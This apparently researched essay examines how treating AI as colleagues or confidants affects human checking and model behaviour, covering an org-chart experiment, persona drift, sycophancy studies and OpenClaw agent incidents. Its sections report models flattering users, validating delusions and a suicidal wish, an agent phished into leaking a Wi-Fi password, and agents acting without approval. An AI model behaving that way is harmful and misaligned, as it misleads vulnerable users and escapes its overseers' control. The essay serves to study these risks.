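| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 9 points lower |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 8 points higher |

The widely quoted fall of 16% in "error catching" is therefore a fall in the F1 score, which also counts false alarms.

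Wiles offers an explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds a mistake in her spreadsheet thinks that she made it, but if she calls the spreadsheet Steve, she may eventually believe that Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

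People blame Steve and Kevin, whereas they would probably make excuses for a tool they liked. The payroll clerks were protecting Pip when they said it was having a bad week, while a manager who assigns more responsibility to ALEX-3 is protecting herself. Both may check the tool's work too little, but only the clerks are indulging it.

Managers at the same companies checked the work of Alex, the human employee, no less well than an AI tool's, so delegating to an employee doesn't by itself explain the drop. HCAMag reports that managers may assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. That would fit with the effect appearing only where AI is already on the organisation chart. It would also mean that the managers were trusting their employer's judgement rather than warming to ALEX-3.

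### Passing the buck, or asking for help?

Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for further review were "just kind of kicking it down the road". Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of her co-authors, told Rogelberg they were passing the buck. The way the researchers set up the choice also allows a kinder interpretation.

When asking for another reviewer carried no penalty, nearly everyone asked. The researchers then changed the rules so that managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. Managers in the AI tool group found only 41% of the errors on average, so asking was the right decision for many of them.

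Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers decided correctly whether to ask for someone else's review, meaning that they asked after doing badly or declined after doing well. At companies with AI on a chart, the AI employee label raised the share of correct decisions by about 17 percentage points, even though these managers checked less well.

The weaker checking could still do harm, because a colleague would have to repeat the work and might check less carefully, knowing that a manager had already reviewed the document. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Heil notes that the researchers did not observe the later review or the final quality of the documents. The extra review might have caught everything the managers missed.

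### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with AI on a chart, as in the full survey, the striking results come from fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each explanation of who drafted the documents. In groups that small, a few careless reviewers could noticeably shift the average. The evidence on blame is weaker than the evidence on checking, because the difference in blame between companies with and without AI on a chart was statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the stricter 5% that is usual.

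Heil points out that this subgroup was not the main comparison the researchers had registered in advance. Researchers who split their data in several ways will sometimes find a difference by luck. Wiles and colleagues did have a theoretical reason for this split. They argue that an AI employee is a credible idea only where the company has made it official. They also split the managers by daily AI use, company size and whether they worked in technology, and none of those splits showed the same pattern. This supports their explanation, but companies that put AI on an organization chart may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. Another team needs to repeat the experiment with several hundred managers from such companies before anyone relies on the result.

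The wording of the three explanations may also be a problem. Managers heard that the AI tool was new to them, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and it is sensible to check a new tool more carefully than one with a six-month record. Time on the team probably isn't the whole explanation, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check Alex's work less carefully. It could still matter more for software than for people. A future version of the study could easily tell managers that they had used the AI tool for six months too.

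Managers' own accounts would not have revealed any of this. In the survey, 66% of managers at companies with AI on an organization chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers.

### Why the press says 18%

The fall is 16% in the preliminary draft of March 2026 and in the abstract of Wiles's April talk at MIT, in MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026). HCAMag reports about 16% from a version released in July. Heil gives 17% for a newer version, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability", which existed by late November.

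The 18% figure appears in BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, published in May. BCG writes that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" but doesn't explain how that relates to the 16%. Any explanation is a guess, but the article may have counted the errors that managers found instead of using the F1 score, since the March draft's figures for errors found imply a fall of about 19%. Or it may have used a slightly different version of the analysis.

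Whom the figure describes matters more than a difference of two percentage points. More than 1,200 managers took the survey, but 813 counted in the experiment, and the effect appeared in a subgroup of fewer than a quarter of those. BCG's summary presents the 18% as the result of a study of more than 1,200 managers, and Rogelberg also describes the effect as though it applied to everyone who reviewed an AI employee's work. Krass correctly says that the differences were insignificant overall and large in the subgroup.

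Rogelberg also reports that managers who heard about an AI employee were 7% more worried about AI replacing them, but the March draft shows no significant effect of the label on worries about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate do worry more about their jobs. This is a correlation, and it might arise because companies that talk this way are also cutting staff.

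### Employees without affection

Joseph Fuller of Harvard thinks companies should treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation (*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, 2026). Wiles and colleagues also want every agent to have a human owner, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. They disagree about which parts of being an employee should apply to an agent. ALEX-3 had a name, a manager and a box on the organization chart, but the managers heard nothing about a probation period or a standard for reviewing its work. The team that treated Team Agent as a new hire gave it small tasks and watched the results, which is much closer to what Fuller recommends. Nobody has yet run an experiment comparing the two kinds of treatment.

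Neither kind requires affection. Wiles and colleagues varied a label and did not ask whether anyone liked ALEX-3. Managers knew it only from a one-paragraph introduction and never conversed with it, so they had little chance to grow fond of it. The closest the researchers came to measuring warmth was asking about comfort with managing an AI employee. At companies without AI on an organization chart, the label made managers 9 percentage points more likely to say they were comfortable with this, and they did not check the work less well. Comfort is not the same as affection, but this result does not support the idea that a warmer attitude is enough to weaken oversight.

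A better test would let managers work with ALEX-3 for several weeks before the review. Half would use a friendly version and half a curt one that was equally good at the job. Within each half, the researchers would present it to some managers as an employee and to others as a tool. They would ask how much each manager liked it, then count the errors each one missed. If managers missed more of the friendly version's errors whether it was called an employee or a tool, affection would be a plausible cause. If only the title mattered, a company that put Pip on its organisation chart could expect the payroll clerks to check the rota less carefully, even if none of them had ever liked Pip.

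## Does the AI itself behave differently when people treat it as a confidant?

The ALEX-3 experiment changed what managers believed about an AI, but not the documents they saw. In everyday use, the AI's output can change too, because a language model's reply depends on what the user types. A payroll clerk who confides in Pip may therefore get tender replies that Pip's vendor never intended.

Users can change a model's behaviour through what they type in a conversation, the instructions and memories the software saves, and the ratings a vendor uses in training. Training has the widest effect because it also changes the tool for people who never confided in it.

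### Measuring whether a model is in character

A vendor first trains a language model on a huge amount of text, and the model learns to write like many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training makes it answer by default as one character, the helpful assistant. Persona drift happens when a model moves away from that character during a conversation.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their weights are public, so researchers can inspect the numbers the models compute.

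For each piece of text it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. Another AI model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one list of numbers for each role. They also averaged the activations from answers the model gave as its ordinary self.

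The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

Assistant Axis = average for the ordinary assistant − average across the roles

The subtraction removes most of what the assistant and the roles have in common, such as the content of the questions, and leaves a direction that runs from the roles towards the assistant. Researchers can measure how far the activations behind any reply point in that direction. The value is high when the model is in its usual character and falls as the model drifts away from it.

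Any set of roles would produce some difference of this kind, so the axis might mean little. But the researchers also looked for the main way the roles differed from one another, without using the assistant's own answers, and found a similar direction. Evaluators and consultants lay at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits at the other.

When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name and maker. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it instead introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

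### What moved the models out of character

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and discussion of the AI's own nature. Another AI model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. People read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural.

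The models stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing, but moved much further away from it in therapy-like conversations and conversations about the AI's nature. This happened regardless of which model played the user.

The models stayed in character when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They drifted out of character after users disclosed something painful, demanded to know what being an AI felt like, or accused the model of hiding behind its training. They also drifted after users asked for a particular literary voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one. An advertising copywriter might therefore cause this drift without confiding in the model or liking it.

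Using a numerical summary of the meaning of the user's latest message, the researchers could explain 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. If so, when a clerk confides in Pip and then asks for next week's rota, Pip should go back to behaving like an ordinary assistant.

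That conclusion may be too strong. Consecutive messages tend to be alike, so a message about a panic attack usually follows others about anxiety. Such a message could predict the model's position well even if the model was responding to the whole conversation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on what came before. A cleaner test would put the same request for a rota at the end of a coding conversation and at the end of a tearful one, then compare the replies.

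In two of their case studies, the user treats the AI as something close to a confidant. In one, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever". In the other, a simulated user told Llama that they were growing attached to it. Llama first said its purpose was to provide assistance, but later wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". It eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise a mental health emergency.

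The user who was attached to Llama was also in distress, so the conversation doesn't show what attachment would have done on its own. None of the main measurements separate attachment from distress either, because the therapy-like conversations were about users' troubles, not their feelings for the AI.

A model that has moved away from the assistant persona isn't necessarily misbehaving, since some of the other characters it can adopt are harmless. But a vendor that sells a scheduling assistant would certainly consider it a fault if the assistant promised to keep a user company forever.

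### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit the drift, which they call activation capping. It sets a floor under the model's position on the axis and leaves the activations alone when they are above it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ (tau) is the floor. The model's position on the axis is ⟨h, v⟩, found by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results.

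Real models have thousands of numbers in each list, but this example uses two. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the floor is 3 and h is (1, 2). The position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 below the floor. The formula therefore adds 0.8 × v to h, which gives (1.48, 2.64), and the new position is exactly 3. If h were (3, 2), the position would be 3.4, which is above the floor, so the formula would change nothing.

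The researchers set the floor close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so capping presumably adjusts many ordinary answers slightly too. They capped neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts written to provoke them, without lowering overall scores on tests of general abilities.

They also replayed the case studies with capping switched on. Llama still engaged with the attached user, but gently suggested that the user also seek contact with other people. The replay used the user's original messages word for word, whereas a real person would have responded to the new replies.

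An employer that rents a closed model can't apply capping itself, because the method needs access to the model's activations, but the vendor could. However, the three models in the study were not among the most capable even in January 2026, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that many newer assistants use. Lu and colleagues leave open how a vendor would run capping in a real product.

### What the software remembers

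A model starts each conversation fresh unless the software carries information over from earlier ones. Many assistants do this by storing a profile of the user, and some agents, such as OpenClaw, keep their personality in files that users can edit.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied whether a user's chat history makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without a student's history, and another model judged whether each answer said the user had done anything wrong.

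With a short memory profile of the student, agreement changed as follows:

| Model | Change in agreement sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% higher |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 16% higher |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it had a student's full conversations instead of a profile. It became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations that belonged to no student.

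Jain and colleagues did not measure whether the students liked the chatbot, and two weeks of ordinary questions were enough to produce these changes. An assistant at work could therefore become more agreeable just because it has built up a record of its user. If a worker is fond of her assistant, an employer who notices the change could easily blame her fondness when the assistant would have changed anyway.

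A larger and more recent test gives less reason to think vendors have fixed the problem than the result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), who work or worked at Meta, tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, published in October. On average, a user profile still increased sycophancy, though some individual models may not have changed.

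Their measure was also stricter. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim called for correction or doubt, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They wrote 3,298 messages, each matched to an invented user and designed to get a model to agree. When they placed that user's profile directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation from an invented user also raised it, even if it came from a different user. Long analytical text slightly reduced it.

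So personal material seems to matter more than the amount of text, although Llama 4 Scout's reaction to artificial conversations shows that models differ. The users were artificial, as in the work on persona drift. Each model also gave only one reply to one prepared message, whereas real users would have answered back.

Users' affection can change how the AI behaves through what they choose to save. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users who treated Claude as a romantic partner and wrote "memory files" to preserve it from one session to the next, recording its name, anniversaries and a shared history. These users were deliberately changing how the model would behave, and wanting to keep a partner explains that much better than convenience does.

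They were using consumer accounts for private relationships. But a team that shares an assistant could do something milder by writing Pip's nickname and jokes into the assistant's standing instructions. Every clerk would then get replies in that character, even those who never liked it.

### Attachment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues found those memory files in a study of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

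One of the ratings was for attachment. At the severe level, a person's identity had become bound up with the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you". Anthropic estimates that this occurred in about 1 conversation in 1,200. Mild attachment, a pleasant routine in which the user stayed independent, occurred in about 1 in 150. This mild form is closer to affection than to attachment in the strict sense, since it involves no distress at losing the AI.

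Where attachment was moderate or severe, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, though romantic partnerships were also common. In most cases, people were attached to Claude itself rather than a character they had invented for it.

The researchers mainly studied what they call disempowerment. They rated each conversation for its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. It arose most often from sycophantic replies, such as Claude answering "CONFIRMED" to a user's theory that they were under surveillance.

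Sharma and colleagues expected attachment to be an amplifying factor, a condition that makes disempowerment more likely without being harmful in itself. They thought an attached user might, for instance, put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests. The results broadly fit this. Conversations with signs of attachment were more likely to have moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among all conversations with that potential, those with stronger attachment more often showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or done something they regretted. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the largest associations with these signs.

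According to Anthropic's summary, the severity of the potential rose with the severity of every amplifying factor. This goes slightly further than the paper, which describes the relationships as mostly steady and names only dependency and vulnerability as clearly showing that pattern.

These are associations, and they have at least two other explanations. A person in crisis may both cling to a chatbot and make decisions she later regrets. The same AI model rated attachment and disempowerment from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have scored highly on both. Even if attachment does lead to harm, it could do so by making the user less critical, without changing Claude's replies.

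The findings apply even less directly to work. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate for an enterprise assistant that people use only for code and spreadsheets would presumably be closer to the software figure, but it might be higher if they also talk to it about personal matters such as divorce.

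### Do people reward the replies that mislead them?

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that, for each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern changed when people had apparently acted on what they were told. For example, users who had sent a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it gave below-average ratings. Those who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know it was false. The ratings were voluntary and each covered a whole conversation, so they don't show which replies people liked or what the same people would have thought of a more cautious answer.

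A vendor that trains its next model to earn more approval might therefore get one that misleads people more. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this step using a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. Companies often use the scores from such a model to train their assistants. The researchers took 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

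That preference model's training had aimed for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which seems to have kept it from simply copying users' tastes, though it didn't correct them either. This is therefore little evidence that users' approval inevitably makes an assistant worse, but a vendor that relied more directly on thumbs-up ratings could get a different result.

### The update of April 2025

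OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 came to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

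An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the reward, the honest reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two count equally and users' tastes stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April. On Sunday the 27th it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

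This is the clearest case of users' approval helping to change a model's character in a way the vendor hadn't intended. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the update crossed a limit the vendor had set for itself. But a thumbs-up measures approval of a reply, not affection for the model, and someone may give one for a correct recipe. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. It said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

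Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of people's choices between AI models' replies, and their results are a reason to be cautious about blaming users' preferences in general. In the collection made by Anthropic, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection that covers five countries.

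Much of that preference was also reasonable, because it appeared where the user's claim was correct. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's judges slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of human feedback may therefore depend a good deal on whom a company asks and how.

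A vendor can also make a model sycophantic through training, without any influence from users. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another AI as the grader. When they told the grader to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when they told it to play those values down. They had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random raised this rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

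Anthropic says sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Yet among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, but people may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI, or different people may have started giving ratings.

### The cost of a warm manner

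Vendors have a commercial reason to make assistants warm, and OpenAI promised a warmer GPT-5 after protests over GPT-4o's removal. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how making a model warmer affects its answers.

They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two versions of Llama, and one model each from the Qwen and Mistral families. They asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

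The warm versions made more mistakes, and the difference depended on what else was in the user's message:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| With an expression of closeness to the model | Not significantly different from the question alone |
| With admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
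| With a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 points |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worst-affected models and conditions, since the average for plain questions is 7.4.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but that accounted for little of the difference. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those versions did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors.

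Users can also make a model less accurate just by telling it to be warm, without any training. When the researchers gave three of the models this instruction, accuracy often fell, though not consistently and by less than it did with training. A team that writes "be kind and encouraging" into its assistant's standing instructions may also be giving up some accuracy for warmth.

The five models date from 2024, and the large vendors use more elaborate training than the study did, which might avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. They suggest training on examples of warm, honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, but they did not test this.

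Most of the evidence on confiding mixes fondness with distress, but this experiment separated them. Sadness made the warm models' extra errors more frequent, closeness made no significant difference, and admiration or deference made them less frequent. The results for closeness and admiration are the most useful for understanding affection. But the researchers expressed each feeling in a short addition to a single question, which is very different from months of friendly conversation.

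If the results carry over to Pip, a clerk who says she is miserable is more likely to get a wrong answer than one who just asks about the overtime rate, but a clerk who says she feels close to Pip is not. Both would be less likely to get a wrong answer if Pip had not been trained to be warm. Users' fondness could still matter indirectly, because a vendor that sees customers enjoying a warm assistant has good reason to make the next one warmer.

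## How does one worker's exception become an organisation's normal practice?

When a vendor makes its assistant warmer, every customer gets the change, but a worker's habit has to spread from one person to the next, and most habits don't spread. Researchers who study accidents and office technology have explained how some exceptions become routine. None of their theories relies on affection, so affection is worth adding only if it explains something they can't.

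Suppose an insurer lets an AI assistant draft letters to customers but requires a claims handler to read every letter in full before it goes out. One busy afternoon, a handler skims a letter instead of reading it in full.

### Accepting the first flaw

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching space shuttles with a fault it knew about. In January 1986 seals called O-rings failed in one of the Challenger's booster rockets, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarises her findings for people who fight wildfires. She calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. People now use the phrase for almost any sloppy habit, but she meant a formal process that NASA repeated before each launch:

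1. Engineers find something that looks like a sign of danger, such as a damaged O-ring.
2. They officially acknowledge that it may be dangerous.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

At each review, reviewers compared the new damage with what had been accepted at the previous one, so the amount they considered acceptable rose as the damage got worse. Vaughan thinks the first acceptance was the critical one, and one manager told her, "You can't go back." Engineers had expected no damage, but decided it was tolerable because a second O-ring would back up the first.

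Engineers didn't recognise the later warnings as warnings. They would trace some damage to a cause, such as a piece of lint on a seal, and then several flights would go well. In January 1985 the worst damage so far followed three very cold nights, but nobody expected such a cold spell again. By the middle of that year the seals were eroding on every flight, and engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the problem.

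Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had followed every rule for launch decisions, although the official inquiry blamed them for breaking safety rules. She also found that the engineers who protested the night before the launch had recommended flying in earlier years.

Vaughan's process would require someone at the insurer to make a decision. For example, if a skimmed letter stated the wrong sum, the team leader might look into it, conclude that customers can always appeal, and allow skimming for short letters. If the handlers just carried on skimming, the result might be the same, but nobody would have reviewed or accepted anything. Drift of use is closer to this second case.

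Affection for an AI tool could influence how people interpret warning signs. In Gkinko and Elbanna's study, employees who thought their corporate chatbot was still learning had a harmless explanation for each mistake. But affection is presumably not necessary, since NASA's engineers also found harmless explanations for problems with the O-rings.

Affection for an AI tool could also affect what people in charge hear about it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares the Challenger disaster with the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, after a piece of foam struck it. Senior NASA officials knew about the problem in each case, but they depended on the project teams to tell them how serious it was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it doesn't require anyone to hide anything. An IT department that hears about an AI assistant only from the team that adores it would be in a similar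 position.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied the friendly-fire downing of two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, which killed 26 peacekeepers. He calls the underlying process practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, explains Snook's four stages. They depend on how closely groups rely on one another (coupling) and on whether people go by the rules or by the task in front of them. The insurer's letters could pass through all four:

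| Stage | Coupling | People go by | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Planners require full reading because the legal team will rely on it |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | Handlers read every letter, though nothing seems to depend on it |
| Applied | Loose | The task | Handlers skim, and show newcomers how |
| Failed | Suddenly tight | The task | The legal team defends a letter in court, assuming someone read it |

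The drift happens between the second stage and the third. Planners tend to write rules for the worst case, and those rules don't fit the work on an ordinary day, so practical people adjust. They ask a colleague how to do a job instead of looking up the procedure. Every day without an accident makes it harder to persuade them that the procedure matters. Each group also assumes that other groups are still following the rules, which is why the legal team is surprised to learn otherwise.

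After a failure, managers usually tighten the rules, and Snook warns that tighter rules leave more room for drift. If an insurer responded by requiring two people to read every letter in full, both might soon start skimming.

Snook's account suggests a way to recognise affection. He describes workers who break rules that get in the way of the job. A worker who is fond of a tool might also break a rule that is easy to follow, for instance by not clicking a button that reports the tool's mistakes. If people skip the button for an assistant they like but press it for an equally useful one they dislike, inconvenience can't be the reason.

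### Faithful and unfaithful uses

In *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use*, DeSanctis and Poole (1994) present a theory of how groups use technologies such as electronic messaging and group decision software. They distinguish a technology's features from its spirit, meaning the values and aims behind it. According to Griffin's textbook chapter *Adaptive Structuration Theory*, a use that fits the spirit is a faithful appropriation and one that thwarts it is an ironic appropriation.

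AURA Lab's *Adaptive structuration theory* gives the example of software that collects everyone's opinions anonymously so that a group can judge ideas on merit. Without changing the software, one team uses it to raise candid concerns and another uses its ranking tool to rubber-stamp whatever the manager prefers.

In this theory, a group's rules last only as long as people act on them, and each repetition makes a way of working more established. One rule can also change another without anyone noticing, which Poole calls interpenetration. The insurer may require handlers to read each letter and to answer customers the same day. After a few months of doing both, "read" could come to mean "glance at". The written rule would be unchanged, and every handler could honestly say she follows it.

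An ironic appropriation need not be harmful, and Griffin notes that it can prompt creativity. Affection for a tool isn't necessarily ironic either. The team that gave Team Agent a "soul" was using it much as its developers intended. If that team had then shown it unapproved files, the same friendly manner could have encouraged both faithful and unfaithful use.

Taken together, the theories give affection a small but possibly important role. It might produce the first exception, which Vaughan considers the critical one, and repetition could then make that exception normal. An auditor who arrived a year later would find people copying their colleagues and might never learn that fondness had started the practice. This is possible in principle, but a deadline could start the same process just as well.

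### OpenClaw comes to the office

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its developer, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, launched it in November 2025. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, explain that OpenClaw's settings files define how it operates, its "soul" and whom it works for. The agent can read and write files, search the web and, if the user allows it, run commands on the computer. People have used it to manage their inboxes, sort sales leads and buy things. Writing a soul for the agent is part of setting up the software and not necessarily a sign of fondness.

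Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for controlling who can access what, so they have a commercial interest in the risks. One of their tests shows how a single exception can become permanent. They had an OpenClaw agent act as an IT helpdesk administrator on a Mac whose user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items in the password store. This let the agent fetch a Wi-Fi password and send it to an attacker over Telegram. People may choose "always allow" because they trust an agent or are fond of it, but many just want to dismiss the pop-up.

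Several employers banned or restricted OpenClaw early. Attack of the Fanboy reports that one company warned its staff on 26 January 2026, before any of them had installed it. A Meta executive told a team that they could lose their jobs for putting it on their regular work laptops. The technology company Valere banned it after an employee mentioned it internally on 29 January. In South Korea, Kakao restricted it on its internal network and work devices, and Naver and Danggeun also imposed limits, according to Financial News (2026).

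In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed related apps. The ban also covered some employees' personal phones, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026).

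These bans are better evidence of what employers feared than of what workers did. The employee at Valere raised the tool openly, which is close to the opposite of drift. The Chinese instruction to report existing installations suggests officials thought some staff had already installed it, but it isn't evidence of how many did. As for motives, Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* attributes the tool's continued growth to people who would rather automate a job than do it by hand.

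Vendors soon offered agents that employers could approve. Palazzolo, in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, told readers to expect "enterprise-ready" versions. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), Perplexity pitched its own agent to businesses as a more secure alternative, and Snowflake released a similar one for office tasks. An exception can also become normal practice in this way, when enough workers want a tool and their employer openly changes the limit by buying an approved version.

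An approved agent can exceed its limits whether or not its users like it. Axios also reports that one of Meta's in-house agents posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee acted on the advice, causing a security incident that gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information.

### Raising lobsters

OpenClaw's emblem is a lobster, and Chinese users call running the agent "raising lobsters". The phrase can make the agent sound like a pet.

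The enthusiasm wasn't all about getting work done. Palazzolo's article carries a photograph of a man in a lobster hat at the Beijing headquarters of Baidu, a technology company. Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* describes Silicon Valley insiders as having "fallen so in love with OpenClaw" that the podcast team at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, dressed as lobsters for an episode. But people who wear a costume for a product are showing that they belong to a crowd, and they may have no feelings about the particular agent on their own computer.

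The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people on Chinese resale platforms began charging to uninstall OpenClaw. Customers who pay to remove it don't seem very attached to it, though they may not be the people who wore the hats, and some may have needed it gone because of their employer. Still, a quick rise in popularity followed by a trade in removals looks more like novelty than affection. To establish affection, a researcher would have to find out whether owners kept the same agent, with its files and history, after the fashion had passed.

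### A trial inbox and a real one

The best-known OpenClaw accident happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she let an OpenClaw agent work on her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of her exchange with the agent.

For weeks, the agent had done well on what she called a toy inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. The compaction dropped her instruction to wait.

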